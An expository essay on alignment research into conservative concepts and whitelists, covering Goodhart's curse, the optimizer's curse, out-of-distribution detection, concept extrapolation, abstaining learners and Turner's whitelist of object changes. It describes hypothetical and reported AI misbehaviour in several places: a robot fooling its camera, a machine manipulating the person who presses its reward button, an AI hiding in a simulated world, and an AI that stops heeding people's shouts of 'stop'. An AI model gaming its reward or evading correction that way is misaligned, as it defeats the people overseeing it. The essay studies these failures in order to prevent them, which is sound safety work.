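A commenter proposed a more direct approach, in which the machine would form a probability distribution over what "burrito" might mean and make the object most likely to be one, rather than the most burrito-like object. Yudkowsky was not convinced that this was equivalent to conservatism. If the approved burritos are fresh and the rejected ones are stale, the most probable burrito might be unnaturally fresh, like the strawberry that is redder than any real one. He granted that a machine that considered enough hypotheses would include the possibility that a burrito can be too fresh. Whether even a conservative boundary would hold up against a powerful search is a harder question, and the answer depends on how many candidates the search covers.

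### Burritos, not pictures of burritos

A good burrito and a poisoned one can produce exactly the same image in a machine's camera. If the machine learns a category of images, it must accept both burritos or reject both, however narrow the category is. Yudkowsky therefore wants the machine to learn a category of the things that cause the images, as represented in its model of the world.

One commenter described an experiment they had heard about from the roboticist Chelsea Finn. Her team demonstrated the behaviour they wanted (the commenter thought it was putting a block into a slot), trained a robot to recognise success, and then trained it to produce what it recognised. The robot held the block so that it appeared to be in the slot in the camera images, though it was far away. The team apparently fixed this by giving the robot data on its joint positions. This is a second-hand account of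 one experiment, but it shows that even a weak system can find this sort of error.

Better sensors solved the problem there, but Taylor et al. doubt that designers can go on adding sensors fast enough to keep up with a highly capable system. They suggest having the machine learn a goal about the world itself. In their example, people want a sandwich in a room. They put one there, and the machine records the state of the world as G. It then scores any other state S by

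U(S) = −‖φ(S) − φ(G)‖²

where φ reduces a state to a short list of features. The closer a state's features are to those of G, the higher it scores. Everything depends on φ. Let A be a state with a real sandwich, and B a state with a photograph in front of the camera, a rock of the right weight on the scale, and a person who has been fooled into pressing the reward button. The sensors give the same readings in both, so φ has to pick up something else.

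Taylor et al. suggest choosing features that help predict future observations. Moving the camera would reveal that B contains only a photograph, so φ should put A and B far apart. But the machine could also create a state C by plugging its sensors into a virtual world that responds to every action as A would. The predicted observations in C would always match those in A, so φ may not distinguish the two.

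They propose to solve this by taking the past into account. Just before the machine enters the virtual world, it can still observe that there is no sandwich, so the features of that earlier state are far from those of A. If φ is allowed to change only slightly from one moment to the next, the features of C must be close to those of the earlier state, and therefore far from those of A. They call this approach plausible and say it needs theoretical and experimental work.

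A machine can also mistake the behavior of the person labeling the examples for the category it is meant to learn. Yudkowsky imagines one user waving strawberries and other objects at a webcam while a second presses a button for each strawberry. As with the reward button in the debate over Armstrong's patches, the machine might take the presses as its goal, then study the second user's psychology and get the button pressed without any strawberries. He suggests tying the concept to a direct relation between the object and the button that leaves out the second user. He offered this as an open problem, and it requires the machine's model to represent the strawberry and the user separately.

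### What standard tools would need

Readers with a background in machine learning have wondered whether any of this is new. One commenter on Arbital reduced it to a classifier with a heavy penalty on false positives (options the classifier accepts and people would reject) and proposed minimising something like

100(1 − λ) × false positive rate + (1 − λ) × false negative rate + λ × complexity

Here a false negative is a good option that the classifier rejects, and λ sets the weight given to simplicity. With equal numbers of good and bad cases and accurate probabilities, the classifier would accept an object only if its probability of being good were about 99% or higher.

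The weakness is that it measures the false positive rate on the negative examples people supplied. If none of them contains ricin, accepting ricin adds nothing to the penalty, whether the weight is 100 or a million. A reader had earlier summed up the idea as a simple classifier that avoids false positives, and Yudkowsky replied that every classifier is supposed to avoid them, and that the difficulty is doing so when the training data are ambiguous in ways nobody has noticed. Taylor et al. add that the negatives in training need to resemble those the classifier will meet later, but an optimizer searches for the odd cases that the training set lacks.

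One-class classification is closer to what Yudkowsky wants, because it can learn from positive examples alone. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) describes the aim as keeping the miss rate, the share of abnormal cases that get through, low for a chosen rate of false alarms. A miss is a false positive for a whitelist, since the system accepts something it should have rejected. A designer might draw the smallest sphere that contains 95% of the burritos. Without some limit on the size of the accepted region, accepting everything would be a trivial solution.

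The method requires clean examples. *Anomaly detection with semi-supervised classification based on risk estimators* (Le, Patra and Ben Taieb, 2023) points out that one-class methods assume their unlabelled training data contain only normal cases. This assumption is reasonable for five burritos that somebody has checked, but poor for a million burrito pictures from the internet. With only five examples, though, the boundary depends almost entirely on which features the designer chose. A small sphere can also contain a poisoned burrito if the poison makes little difference to the measured distance, so being small does not make the sphere a simple concept.

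A third tool estimates a probability density p(x) from the examples and accepts anything above a threshold. Tenenbaum objected that setting the threshold in a principled way still requires negative examples, because the right value may vary by orders of magnitude between concepts. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) trained several kinds of model on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The models gave higher densities to pictures of house numbers than to the photographs they had trained on, so no threshold, however it was chosen, would accept most of the photographs and exclude those pictures.

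Part of the explanation is that the densest point can be quite unlike a typical one. If a bent coin lands heads 60% of the time, the likeliest single sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but it practically never occurs, because typical sequences contain about 600 heads. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) suggested that something similar happens with images, since earlier work had shown that the model trained on the photographs never generated anything that looked like a house number, even though it gave house-number images higher density. The paper proposed a test for whether new data are typical, but the results for the same pair of datasets varied drastically between kinds of model.

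Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, showed that better estimates alone would not solve the problem, because probability density depends on how one describes the objects. Suppose strawberries have diameters spread evenly between 2 and 4 centimetres. Measured by diameter, every size in that range has the same probability density. Measured by volume, the same strawberries have a probability density four times as high at the smallest size as at the largest, so a threshold could reject the large ones.

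*Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) recommends comparing an object's density under the examples with its density under a second dataset. The ratio doesn't change with the scale, which answers Le Lan and Dinh's objection. But somebody has to supply the second dataset, which means deciding in advance what the burritos should be distinguished from, and the conservative boundary was meant to avoid that decision. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) reports that density models still often score unfamiliar data above familiar data, and that partly trained models mostly detect unfamiliar data better than fully trained ones.

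### Extending a concept instead of shrinking it

Stuart Armstrong, who had earlier suggested learning from patches, later took almost the opposite approach to Yudkowsky's. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, he explains how a machine might extend a concept to situations its examples did not cover. The underlying problem, which he calls model splintering, is that the features that defined a goal stop occurring together as the world, or the machine's understanding of it, changes.

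In Armstrong's toy case, every picture of a smiling person has the word "happy" written on it and every picture of an unsmiling person has "sad". A machine can earn its reward by attending to either the face or the word. Once it can change the words, they no longer have to match the faces, and it could put "happy" on an unsmiling face. Armstrong wants the machine to detect this and produce several possible interpretations of the reward. A conservative boundary would resolve the ambiguity by admitting only smiling faces with the word "happy" on them.

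Unlabelled data can help a machine find candidate features. Suppose the training pictures show either a zero above a zero or a one above a one. People see two features, the upper digit and the lower digit, but any curve in either digit would also distinguish the pictures. Given many unlabelled pictures of a zero above a one, the machine can infer that the upper and lower digits are the features that vary separately. Pictures that combined the left half of one digit with the right half of another would suggest different features. Armstrong says his company, Aligned AI, could do this with fairly standard training methods.

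The two approaches differ most when the examples are too narrow. Armstrong's favourite case is the path from the declaration that "all men are created equal" to votes for women. A conservative boundary around the voters of 1776 would never have extended to women. Such narrowness hardly matters for burritos, because the machine can keep making the old kind, but it could matter a great deal for something like human flourishing.

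If several extrapolations remain plausible, Armstrong suggests being conservative across them, for example by adding up the logarithms of their scores. The logarithm falls steeply near zero, so high scores on some extrapolations cannot easily make up for a very low score on another. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked about extrapolations that conflict directly, such as one that favours a large bank balance forever and one that favours a large balance until some arbitrary date and a small one afterwards. After that date, no balance satisfies both. Armstrong replied that the machine should ignore a reversal for which there was no evidence, but he also called the conservative combination a placeholder that would not always work. He had no proof that extrapolation succeeds in general and considered this mainly an experimental question.

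He thought it was harder to get the right candidate onto the list than to choose among the candidates. Conservative boundaries have the same problem. Taylor et al. suggest defining a conservative concept as the set of unambiguously positive things, which a machine could find by accepting only what every plausible candidate accepts. A burrito cooked in a new way could then pass, as long as all the candidates accepted it. But if none of the candidates excludes ricin, they will all accept a poisoned burrito too.

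## How narrow the boundary has to be

How narrow a category has to be depends on how many options the machine compares. If a small fraction of the burritos in a category are poisoned, a machine choosing among three probably won't come across one, but a machine comparing a million probably will. If leaving the poison in makes a burrito cheaper, a machine that ranks by cost will then choose it. As a rule, the share of accepted options that are bad has to be far smaller than one divided by the number of options the machine compares. A looser boundary is enough only if bad options tend to score no better than good ones.

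### Why selection finds the mistakes

Decision analysts have studied a simpler version of this problem, called the optimizer's curse. Whoever picks the alternative with the highest estimated value tends to pick one whose value is overestimated. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gives an example with three alternatives, each truly worth zero. The estimates are unbiased, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 1, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so the chooser is disappointed by that amount on average. With 30 alternatives, the disappointment is about two standard deviations, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. With a million, it would be nearly five.

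The curse favours actions whose value is hardest to estimate. In an example from Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, five actions are each worth $10, and the estimates of their value have a standard deviation of $2. Five other actions each lose $20, but their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. One of the losing actions will have the highest estimate about nine times in ten.

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. For example, IBM once paid programmers by the line of code, which gave them a reason to write unnecessary lines. Yudkowsky combined this law with the optimizer's curse and called the result Goodhart's Curse. If a system maximises U, a stand-in for what people value (V), it will tend to choose options where U overestimates V.

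For a whitelist, U is the selection criterion s(x), applied to every option x in the category. V equals s(x) if the option is actually acceptable and is far lower if it is a false positive. U and V differ only for false positives, so the curse can do harm only there. Ranking by cost is enough to lead the machine to the poisonous pink paint, even if it isn't looking for mistakes.

### Comparing the error rate with the search

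An example with invented numbers shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose one accepted option in 1,000 is bad. The scores of good options follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Bad options also average 0, but their standard deviation is 3, because ignoring safety makes some very cheap and others useless. The machine draws candidates independently and picks the highest-scoring one.

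| Candidates compared | Average number of bad candidates | Average score of the best good candidate | Chance that a bad candidate wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 2.5 | about 2% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 3.8 | about 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 4.9 | over 99.9% |

A set of 100 candidates includes a bad one about one time in ten, and the bad one then wins about one time in five. Among 10,000 candidates there are usually several bad ones, each with roughly a 10% chance of beating a score of 3.8. Among a million, the best bad candidate averages 9.7, about twice the score of the best good one. The boundary is equally accurate in all three cases. A team that tested the machine with searches of 100 candidates would see a bad result about once in fifty runs and might reasonably call it a rare fault, but with more computing power the same machine would produce bad results almost every time.

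The designer can remove the danger by making the boundary accurate enough that the search is unlikely to include any bad candidates. If a share ε of accepted options is bad and the machine compares N independent candidates, the chance of including at least one bad one is

1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ ≈ Nε, when Nε is small

With a million candidates and an error rate of 1 in 100 million, the chance that the candidates include a bad option is just under 1%. The chance of choosing a bad option can't be higher than that, however well bad options score, because the optimizer can only choose from the candidates.

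A search through a million candidates is not large, since a plan with only 20 yes-or-no decisions has 1,048,576 versions and each further decision doubles the number. But many of these versions will be nearly identical, and a boundary will usually judge a group of near-identical versions all correctly or all wrongly. If a million candidates fall into 1,000 such groups, the designer needs an error rate of only about 1 in 100,000 for the same protection, though it may be hard to tell how many groups there are. A machine may also never list its candidates. Arbital points out that a system that improves one plan by small steps, each raising the score, still selects from a large space and still follows any upward errors in the score.

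Checking the error rate is also difficult. To be 95% confident that it is below 1 in 100 million, someone would have to inspect about 300 million randomly chosen accepted options without finding a bad one. Even that would establish the rate only for the kind of options sampled. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes two relevant effects. In the regressional kind, a measure equals the goal plus some noise, so a high measurement is partly luck. In the extremal kind, selection moves the system into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. The paper's example is an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design speed. Similarly, a boundary that is wrong once in 100 million ordinary burritos could be wrong far more often among burritos that cost a tenth of the usual price.

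In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. They say a trained model always retains some error because its data and capacity are limited and its training stops before reaching the optimum. They conclude that developers need a principled limit on how hard they optimize general-purpose AI. The premise about error is hard to dispute, but it doesn't establish that strong optimization will usually end badly, which they consider the plausible default. In the illustration, an error rate of 1 in 100 million leaves a search of a million candidates safe 99% of the time.

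A machine that stops at the first acceptable option escapes part of this problem, since it doesn't compare scores. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied language models that wrote programs until one passed a set of automatic tests. The tests act as a permitted category. Some programs passed despite bugs, and a larger set of hidden tests revealed many of these bugs. Allowing more attempts didn't lower the share of passing programs that were wrong, and that share was higher for weaker models.

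The best limit on attempts was often below ten, even when computing cost nothing. If a model needed many attempts, the problem was usually hard for it, and a program that finally passed was more likely to be wrong. These numbers are specific to 2024 models, but the reason is general. Suppose one proposal in a million is good and the category rejects 99.9% of bad ones. It still accepts about 1,000 bad proposals for each good one. For a task as hard as copying a strawberry cell by cell, these false acceptances could matter more than any contest between scores.

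### When the bad options do not win

If bad options in the illustration had the same distribution of scores as good ones, each candidate would be equally likely to win, so the winner would be bad one time in 1,000 whether the machine compared a hundred candidates or a million. If bad options tended to score lower, a larger search would make the machine safer. A designer who can't make the boundary more accurate might therefore choose a criterion that doesn't favor bad options.

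But even a modest advantage matters in a large search. If the bad options had a standard deviation of 1.5 instead of 3, one of them would still win nearly half of the searches with a million candidates.

Scott Garrabrant, who co-wrote the paper on Goodhart's law, found that strong selection does no harm when a measure and an option's real quality follow a joint normal distribution with a positive correlation. With a correlation of 0.5, the best-scoring of a million options would score about 4.9 standard deviations above the mean, and its real quality would average about 2.4 above. The score overstates the option's quality, but choosing the highest score is still the best way to get high quality.

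Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, explain why the shape of the distributions matters. They write the measure as U = V + X, where V is the real value and X is an error that doesn't depend on V. A normal distribution has light tails, so extremes become rare very quickly. If an option is at least four standard deviations above the mean, the chance that it is at least five above is less than 1%. When value and error are both normal, a very high total therefore most likely combines a fairly high value with a fairly high error. With heavy tails, extremes are much less rare, and a very high total usually comes from one extreme component. If the error has sufficiently heavier tails than the value, that component is almost always the error.

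Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, state this as two theorems about the average value of options whose score U exceeds a threshold t. As t rises:

- If X has light enough tails and V has no upper limit, the average value rises without limit.
- If X has heavy tails and those of V are sufficiently lighter, the average value falls back to what it would be without any selection.

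According to the paper, this could model a satisficer that picks at random among acceptable actions, so a threshold does not protect against heavy-tailed errors. In the second case, selection is useless but not harmful. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls this a weak Goodhart's law, and calls it strong when further optimization harms the goal.

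Both theorems assume that the error is independent of the value, which seems unlikely for a learned category. Kwa and colleagues use an example to show how much this assumption matters. Suppose V has a standard deviation of 1. For mediocre options, those with V between −1 and 1, the machine's error averages zero and has a standard deviation of 2. The machine judges every other option perfectly. All the tails are light and no estimate is biased. But an option that scores above 6 is over a million times as likely to be mediocre as excellent, because the machine overrates only mediocre options. However high the threshold is, almost all the options that pass it have a value of at most 1.

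The illustration with good and bad candidates works similarly. The bad candidates win because their scores vary more. Heavy tails aren't the cause, since both groups' scores are normally distributed.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, replace the assumption of independence with particular forms of dependence. If value and error are jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c, the average value of options that score above a high threshold m is approximately

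(a + c) / (a + b + 2c) × m

When the value varies more than the error, a + c is always positive, so harder selection helps. When the error varies more, a + c can be negative, and harder selection then reduces the average value. With a = 1, b = 9 and c = −2, for instance, each extra unit of score lowers the average value by about a sixth of a unit, even though everything is normally distributed. The paper also gives a heavy-tailed example in which large errors tend to go with low values. In one version, the value averages 1 overall but only about 0.0001 among options that score above 100.

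Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which are networks trained to predict how people would rate an answer, and found that their scores were probably light-tailed. That is mildly reassuring, since light-tailed scores usually imply light-tailed errors. But in earlier experiments, strong optimization against small reward models lowered the real quality of the answers. Kwa and colleagues think this happened because the errors were not independent of the answers' real value.

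*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) uses a different measure of error, a reward model's typical error. It analyses a system that generates N answers and returns the one the reward model scores highest, and proves that no guarantee can limit the system's loss to less than about the two-thirds power of that error. Even with a well-chosen N, a typical error of 0.001 could therefore mean a loss of about 0.01, ignoring constants.

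A reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* argued that modeling a measure as a value plus random noise is too simple. People choose a measure because it works in ordinary conditions, and in other conditions it may have nothing to do with what they want, as with Hibbard's smiles. This objection applies especially to learned categories, because their examples all come from ordinary conditions. The tail results are best read as warnings about what can go wrong even when conditions don't change.

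### What a tighter boundary costs

The ten-feature strawberry had a separate approved range for each feature. This kind of boundary is easy to draw, but it gets looser as the number of features grows. The approved ranges form the sides of a box, and the share of the box that lies in the middle 90% of every range is 0.9ⁿ for n features, which is 35% for ten features and about 0.5% for fifty. So in about 99.5% of a fifty-feature box, at least one feature is in the outer 10% of its range.

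The box also limits each feature separately, without accounting for how features are related. A wide strawberry is usually heavy, but the box allows one that is as wide as the widest approved example and as light as the lightest. A boundary based on all the features together can exclude such combinations. The sphere that allowed only strawberries within a distance of 1 from the typical one takes up about 0.25% of the ten-feature box. With fifty features, a sphere of that radius would take up less than one part in 10²⁷ of the box.

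Trimming each range, the obvious repair, rejects many good strawberries. If the fifty features vary independently and each range includes 90% of good strawberries, only about 0.5% of good strawberries will pass all fifty tests. To keep 90% of them, each range would have to include 99.8%. Trimming also leaves the box with corners, and a machine that minimises a linear objective will choose a corner.

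Even a good measure of unusualness makes the designer give up some good options. Suppose the machine has 1.25 million good proposals and the same number of bad ones, and scores each for unusualness. Good proposals average 0 and bad ones average 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. If the machine accepts everything below 0.85, it admits about a million good proposals and a thousand bad ones. To reduce the chance of admitting any bad ones to 1%, it must lower the limit to about −1.65, which leaves 62,000 good proposals, about 94% fewer than before.

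How much it loses depends on how well the score distinguishes good proposals from bad ones. If bad proposals averaged 3 instead of 4, a narrower limit could compensate, but only about 5,000 good ones would remain. If the score didn't reflect the poison at all, bad proposals would average 0 like the good ones, and no limit would separate them.

Losing good options hardly matters for burritos, but it does matter when the task calls for something new, such as a medicine or a way of growing strawberries cell by cell, because people then want the unusual proposals. Stroebl and colleagues observe that wrongly rejecting a solution is usually less of a problem than wrongly accepting one, since the system can generate more. But it then has to keep searching, and the longer it searches, the more chances it has to accept a wrong solution.

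People may also lose patience with a very cautious AI. Arbital describes an AI that avoids anything its users might strongly dislike, and warns that enough caution to make it safe could stop it from acting at all. If the caution were merely inconvenient, programmers might turn the caution off in cases that seemed safe. The AI's search would then exploit any mistake in how they defined "safe-seeming".

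### Loopholes in "conservative"

Smith and Winkler's remedy for the optimizer's curse is to distrust high estimates. The chooser treats each estimate as uncertain evidence, combines it with a prior expectation using Bayes' rule, and compares the results. In the first illustration, a machine given both distributions could calculate that a candidate with a score of 2 has a 0.2% chance of being bad. The chance rises to 29% at a score of 4 and 96% at a score of 5. The machine could therefore reject the candidates that would otherwise win.

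The machine would need to know how common bad options are and how their scores vary. Arbital warns that a wide enough search will find any large flaw in these assumptions too. If the machine underestimates how uncertain it is about one unusual kind of burrito, it will discount those burritos too little and rank them at the top.

Yudkowsky has the same worry about conservatism itself. According to Arbital, safety depends heavily on the rule that a powerful system must stay within a conservative boundary, so the definition of "conservative" can't have any loopholes. He thinks the central idea might be simple enough to have none, but doesn't claim to know.

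The strawberry sphere limits only the total distance from the typical strawberry, which could leave a loophole. When all ten features affected the cost equally, the cheapest strawberry differed only a little from the typical one on each. But if the cost depends on a single feature, the machine can use the whole allowance on that one and leave the other nine exactly typical. If that feature is the thickness of a protective skin, the skin may end up too thin to protect the strawberry. A limit on each feature would prevent this, but would bring back the corners of the box.

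Yudkowsky suggests that the machine also reject any option that is the only one in the conservative category with some special property the search was looking for. Suppose thousands of pink paints pass as normal and just one of them costs less than a penny a litre. That paint may be normal by the usual tests, but it is suspicious that the search found the only one that cheap.

He also points out that every event the machine plans is special in at least one way, because the machine has planned it, so a strict version of the test would reject everything. Rankings raise a similar problem. In a list without ties, one paint is the cheapest. If the machine rejects it for that reason, the next one becomes the cheapest and must be rejected too, until none are left. The designer would have to say which properties make an option suspicious, and that definition could have loopholes of its own.

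A version that looked for large gaps in the scores might avoid the regress, but it would catch only isolated mistakes. In the illustration with a million candidates, about 53 bad options outscore the best good one, so a test for uniqueness might well let the top-scoring one through. The test would be most useful when the boundary was already accurate enough to leave only one or two bad options in the search.

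### Staying with the clear cases

One reply, from a debate about how an AI could report whether a diamond was safe, is that the machine doesn't need to get the boundary right. If somebody takes a diamond apart atom by atom and puts it back together, people may disagree about whether it is still the same diamond. A planner doesn't have to settle that question. It only needs a test that correctly classifies the easy cases and some of the harder but unambiguous ones, and labels the rest "ambiguous". It can then choose a plan that leaves the diamond untouched in its case.

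This is a good answer to the objection that a safe category requires a complete definition. People make burritos without deciding exactly when a burrito becomes a wrap, and a machine could too. The proposal also explains what narrowing does when it works. In the illustration of unusual proposals, lowering the limit from 0.85 to −1.65 excluded the doubtful cases, kept the clear ones, and reduced the risk to 1%.

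But a dangerous mistake may not look doubtful to the machine. If its features don't detect the poison in a burrito, the burrito will look like a clear case. "Clear" is another learned category with its own false positives, and the machine will select among the options that fall inside it. The error rate for "clear" therefore also has to be well below one divided by the size of the search. The planner can leave a wide margin, but this helps only with errors that the machine can tell are close to the boundary.

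Doubtful cases may also become clear to the AI as it learns more. In an example from Arbital, programmers define human values in terms of human brains, and the definition is subtly wrong. While the AI knows little about brains, it is uncertain about what people value and takes their protests seriously. Later it scans a brain in detail and concludes that, under its definition, it should give people heroin. The case is now clear to the AI, so it no longer treats shouts of "stop!" as evidence. An AI that keeps to clear cases would be safer if it also needed people's approval before treating a new kind of case as clear.

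### Does an agent look for its own mistakes?

A more fundamental objection is that a sensible agent would never run such a search. One critic accepted the mathematics of the optimizer's curse but tested the argument on his brother, who cares about him, though presumably not perfectly. If any imperfection in a goal becomes disastrous under enough optimization, a superintelligent version of his brother should create a future the critic would hate. He thought this was plainly false and concluded that the argument from Goodhart's Curse proves too much.

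He gave a reason why it might fail. Someone who rates a trillion plans and carries out the highest-rated one will probably choose a plan that merely looks good. But an intelligent person can foresee this and decide not to choose plans that way. The same person could avoid changes that would make them stop caring about their brother while becoming more intelligent. On this view, wanting something differs from searching for whatever most strongly triggers one's idea of it. The critic later described his presentation as somewhat confused, but published it anyway.

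He is right that an imperfect goal isn't always fatal. In the calculations, the outcome depends on the error rate, the size of the search and the scores of the mistakes. A person who considers a few dozen birthday presents for a brother is very unlikely to choose a terrible one by accident.

The evidence about brothers is weaker than it looks, though. Nobody has seen a human being compare a trillion plans, so the claim about a superintelligent brother relies on introspection. Evolution also had a long time to shape how people care about their relatives, and engineers may not know how to reproduce the result. More importantly for a whitelist, a machine that ranks its options by score can choose a bad one without trying to exploit flaws in its own concepts. The foresight the critic describes would have to change how the machine selects, for instance by making it choose an ordinary option instead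 of the best one. If it still compares a million options and takes the one with the highest score, knowing about the curse doesn't make its boundary more accurate.

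## Restricting the means and flagging unusual steps

Even a boundary with no errors would restrict only results, and a machine can reach a harmless result by drastic steps. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of asking a machine for a plan to find a cure for Parkinson's disease. One plan rents computers and searches efficiently through possible remedies. Another builds large numbers of robotic laboratories, which run experiments quickly but badly damage the biosphere. Both plans might produce the same pill, in which case testing the pill would not reveal which plan was used.

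The designer could count the biosphere as part of the result, but the category would then have to describe the whole world instead of a pill. Yudkowsky instead proposes limiting the steps as well as the result.

### Ordinary steps

Conservative planning means preferring plans whose steps resemble those in approved plans or the usual ways of getting the same result. In Arbital's example, a machine tasked with making a burrito buys ingredients from a shop and cooks them rather than building nanomachines to assemble one. In another, a machine observes human players running around inside a video game and then has to get a box to the end of the room. The box's carrier could fly, but the machine keeps it on the ground because the players stayed on the ground in every demonstration.

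The restriction can act as a backup to a measure of side effects. Suppose people ask a machine for pink cars, and a loophole in the measure lets it turn all matter within reach into pink cars. The plan would include taking stars apart for material. Nobody makes cars that way, so this step would stand out even though the measure had missed it. A harmful plan would have to get past both safeguards, though a strong search may find one that does.

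A common way to get something is not always an approved way. Arbital says that a conservative machine asked to produce smiles might give people existing drugs, such as heroin, rather than invent new ones. A machine asked for a strawberry might likewise steal one, since stealing is a well-established way to get strawberries. A planner that copies only approved plans avoids both outcomes but has fewer examples to learn from.

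Ordinary steps can also add up to a very unusual plan. Buying tomatoes is ordinary, but a machine might buy every tomato in the city to be sure of getting a good one. The ten-feature box had the same weakness, because it checked each feature separately. A planner therefore has to compare whole plans with approved ones, and whole plans vary much more than single steps.

Arbital describes two ways to use a measure of unusualness. The planner can look for a plan with few or no unusual steps, or it can produce whichever plan seems best and mark the unusual steps for a person to check before it acts. If the nanomachine burrito has the fewest side effects, a planner that avoids unusual steps will still never propose it, while a planner that flags them lets a person decide. But flagging also lets the planner search a much wider range of plans, so it is more likely to find one with a dangerous step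 that it fails to mark. Yudkowsky wants some flags to be automatic, so that the machine always asks before it develops any new technology or takes over new resources.

### Learners that abstain

To flag a doubtful step, a machine has to recognise when its examples don't settle the matter. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, set out a framework, known as KWIK, for learners that either answer accurately or abstain. The true rule h* belongs to a set H of candidates that the learner knows. The learner receives one input x after another, in whatever order is worst for it, and must meet these conditions:

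- If it gives an answer ŷ, then |ŷ − h*(x)| must be at most ε. A single worse answer makes the whole run a failure, and the chance of a failed run must be at most δ.
- If it abstains, it observes the correct label, sometimes with noise. The number of abstentions must stay within a fixed limit.

When the set of candidates H is finite and the labels have no noise, the learner can keep every candidate that fits the labels so far. It answers only if they all agree, and otherwise abstains and asks for the label. Each label it asks for eliminates at least one candidate, so it abstains at most |H| − 1 times. Li and colleagues imagine a bar where one regular always starts a fight unless a particular peacemaker is also there. With 20 regulars there are over a million possible groups, but only 20 × 19 = 380 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker, so the learner asks about at most 379 groups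 and never predicts wrongly.

This kind of guarantee suits a whitelist better than an error rate measured on a sample does, because it holds for any sequence of inputs, including one that results from the learner's own choices.

But it holds only if the true rule is in H, so it gives no protection against a poison that every candidate overlooks. MIRI points out that the actual universe won't be among the hypotheses a machine can hold, and explored a weaker assumption. The machine has a prior Q, which may be wrong, but which gives every possibility f at least 1/k of its probability under the unknown correct prior P:

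Q(f) ≥ P(f)/k

If k is 1,000, any event the machine assigns a one-in-a-billion chance has at most a one-in-a-million chance under P. MIRI's early results suggested that, under this assumption, a learner could avoid catastrophes in at least some settings.

The number of questions can also become impractically large. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) gives a case in which the learner must find the one positive example among 2ⁿ possibilities, and may not be sure of the rule until it has seen 2ⁿ − 1 of them. Li and colleagues give another case, closer to a permitted category, in which the rule is a list of conditions that must all hold, such as "fresh, cooked and free of toxins". With n possible conditions, an abstaining learner may need around 2^(n/2) questions, whereas one that guesses "no" whenever it is unsure makes at most n + 1 mistakes. For 40 possible conditions,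 that is about a million questions, compared with at most 41 mistakes.

For a whitelist, "no" is usually the safe guess. The learner accepts an option only when every remaining candidate rule allows it, so all 41 mistakes would be good options that it rejected. A machine could therefore learn such a rule with little harm if rejecting doubtful options is acceptable and somebody tells it when it has rejected a good one.

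*Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) assigns separate penalties to mistakes and abstentions, and treats KWIK as roughly the case in which the penalty for a mistake is infinite. If the penalties are finite, the designer can set a threshold for asking. For example, if the penalty for a mistake is 1,000 times the penalty for a question, the machine should ask whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds 1 in 1,000. *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (2021) notes that abstaining is a short-term measure in KWIK, and studies learners that can abstain indefinitely. That seems closer to the position of a planner that keeps inventing new methods, since it might never run out of questions.

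### Tanks or sunny days

Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* recounts an old fable about a neural network trained to detect tanks hidden in a forest. The photographs with tanks were all taken on sunny days and the rest on cloudy days, so the network learned to recognise the weather. Taylor and colleagues tell a version with Soviet and American tanks, and also report a similar story from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich, whose laboratory trained a classifier that identified bugs on microscope slides with remarkable accuracy. The classifier was using the size of the bubbles in the slides, which differed between types of bug because the laboratory had prepared each type's slides on a different day.

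If an abstaining learner had both "tank" and "bright picture" among its candidates, it would ask the user before classifying a bright picture of an empty forest. But a learner that has considered only brightness may ask useless questions. In Arbital's example, it shows the user meaningless fields of pixels at various levels of brightness. The user labels them all "not tanks", which only refines the wrong concept, so that just very sunny pictures count as tanks.

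The machine needs to detect that the user could have meant something else. Arbital suggests blocking the concept the machine has learned and checking whether a different one also fits the examples. Another suggestion is to generate random instances of the learned concept and see whether a second program can distinguish them from the real examples. If the machine had learned to recognize bright pictures instead of tanks, the second program could easily tell the two sets apart, because random bright pictures contain no tanks.

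A commenter thought that a moderately sophisticated system could already predict what a person would say about such a picture, so the problem would be how to motivate the system. The reply was that designers can't assume the machine has this ability while it is still learning what a "user" is or wants.

Examples of approved methods are ambiguous in the same way. If a person cooked every approved burrito in a kitchen, the examples fit the rules "cook the food", "work in a kitchen" and "get a person to do it". A machine that learned only the last rule might get its burrito by threatening a cook.

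### A whitelist of changes to objects

Designers can also restrict methods by what they do to nearby objects. In 2018 the researcher Alexander Turner, writing as TurnTrout, in *Worrying about the Vase*, proposed a whitelist of changes. His example is a robot that knocks over a vase while moving a box across a room. He allows a few kinds of change and penalises the rest:

1. The machine divides what it observes into objects and gives each a set of probabilities for what it might be, such as a vase or a heap of shards.
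2. People show it examples of acceptable changes, which go on the whitelist.
3. After each action, the machine calculates how much probability has moved from one kind of object to another.
4. If the change is not on the whitelist, the machine loses reward in proportion to the amount that moved.

If the agent used to assign 95% probability to an object being a vase and now assigns 95% to its being a heap of shards, about 0.9 of the probability has moved and the penalty is large. The whitelist permits each change in one direction only, so permission to mend a vase doesn't include permission to break one.

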